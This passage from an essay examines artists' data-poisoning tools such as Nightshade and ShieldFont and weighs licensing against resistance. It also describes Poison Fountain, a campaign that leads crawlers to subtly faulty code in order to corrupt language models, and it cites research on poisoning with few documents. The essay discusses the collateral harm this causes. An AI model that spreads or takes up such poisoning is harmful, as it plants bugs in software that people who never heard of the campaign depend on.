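The tactic has spread to musicians and type designers, whereas you would expect fewer people to take it up, or only in tamer forms, if commerce were absorbing it. Lovelace reports in *Meet the computer scientist seeking to save human creativity* that musicians have HarmonyCloak, a tool from a team led by the computer scientist Jian Liu, and that Zhao has begun working on ways to detect AI-made music. Foley (2026) reports in *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* that type designers released ShieldFont in July 2026, a free font in six weights intended to spoil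 unauthorised training.

The most aggressive version is Poison Fountain, which a small anonymous group launched in January 2026. The group asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to computer code with subtle mistakes. A member told The Register that some of the group worked at large American AI companies, and that research on how few documents it takes to poison a language model had inspired the project.

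That research probably gives them less hope than they think, because its trigger phrase appeared nowhere in the clean data, whereas faulty code has to compete with all the correct code in the training set.

Poison Fountain's aims also differ from the illustrators'. Its founders regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it, so no licence fee or opt-out form would satisfy them. They would be very hard to buy off, but they are of little use as allies to artists who want consent and payment.

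Poisoning could also harm people outside the dispute. If Nightshade works, someone who asks for a picture of a car gets a cow. A programmer who trusts a chatbot and has never heard of the campaign could put faulty code into software that people depend on. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) warned of a "huge risk of collateral damage" and described poisoning as both a protest and a security concern. Agnew and colleagues had already accepted that people would sometimes use resistance against beneficial AI, and called this "a feature, not a bug", because builders would then need the consent of everyone they affect. That argument is more persuasive for a tool that protects the user's own pictures than for one that harms strangers.

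Treating poisoning as a security threat may matter more to illustrators than any licensing deal. Hebdige noticed that the press and the police could tame a subculture by redefining its members. If lawmakers come to see all poisoning as an attack on infrastructure, they may write rules that cover both an artist who alters her own painting and an anonymous group that plants bugs, and artists would lose their tool without being offered anything in return.

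### Would absorption be a defeat?

Whether a licence is a victory depends on what the artist wanted. Shan and colleagues report that one respondent to the 2023 Glaze survey would have accepted generators trained with permission and payment, but only if people also had to pay to use any AI software that contained the pictures. That condition rules out the free, downloadable models that forgers fine-tune. Even this respondent, who was willing to sell, would have objected to the free model that Ogbogu Kalu made from Hollie Mengert's work.

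Paying artists for training data doesn't address what the artists in that survey feared most. About 97% thought AI mimicry would make some artists' jobs less secure, 88% thought it would discourage new students, and 94% expected it to affect newer artists' job security. A licence pays artists for pictures they already have. Someone leaving art school has few pictures to license and will compete for a first commission against a generator trained on established artists' work. So a licensing deal could satisfy established artists and leave newcomers worse off.

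When some artists license their work, Nightshade becomes less useful to those who refuse. It depends on many artists using it, and an artist who licenses her work has less reason to poison it. Licensed pictures also dilute the poison. At the 2% ratio from the Nightshade tests, every 1,000 clean dragon pictures that artists sell to a trainer raise the number of poisoned ones needed to corrupt the model's concept of a dragon by 20. But nobody has a duty to stay poor for someone else's protest, and a refuser who can still keep her own pictures out of a model hasn't lost because a colleague sold hers.

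#### Co-optation or settlement

The same licensing payment can absorb artists' resistance or reflect their bargaining power. Suppose a trainer offered ArtStation $30 million a year, roughly what Shutterstock's first deals were worth. If the site signed up all 10 million registered users by default, it could pay them $3 each, satisfy the trainer, and tell the press that it pays artists. If it instead asked each artist first and 100,000 agreed, they would get $300 each. The trainer would surely pay less for 1% of the artists, but even if it cut its offer by nine tenths, each would still get $30, ten times as much as under the default arrangement. Artists have bargaining power only if their work is excluded unless they agree.

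Artists also have to be able to refuse AI training without losing much. If a site buried the work of artists who refused, or shut them out of search, most would agree to training without being persuaded. ArtStation does well here, since search engines can still find work tagged NoAI.

A settlement should also come up for renewal. A trained model can't easily forget a picture, so the artist's bargaining power is over the next model. Unlike a permanent licence sold for a single payment, one that covers a named model or a few years makes the trainer negotiate again. Fair-trade growers learned that a price loses value when nobody has to renegotiate it. It would help if artists' own organisations did the negotiating and the trainer published how much of the money reached the people who made the pictures, because an agency can truthfully report a large deal while its contributors get a few dollars.

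Finally, artists should still have their tools after a licensing deal. A company that licenses a painting can fairly ask for an uncloaked file. If it also asked the artist to stop cloaking all their other work, or offered the lab money to withdraw Nightshade, it would be paying to end the resistance rather than for the pictures.
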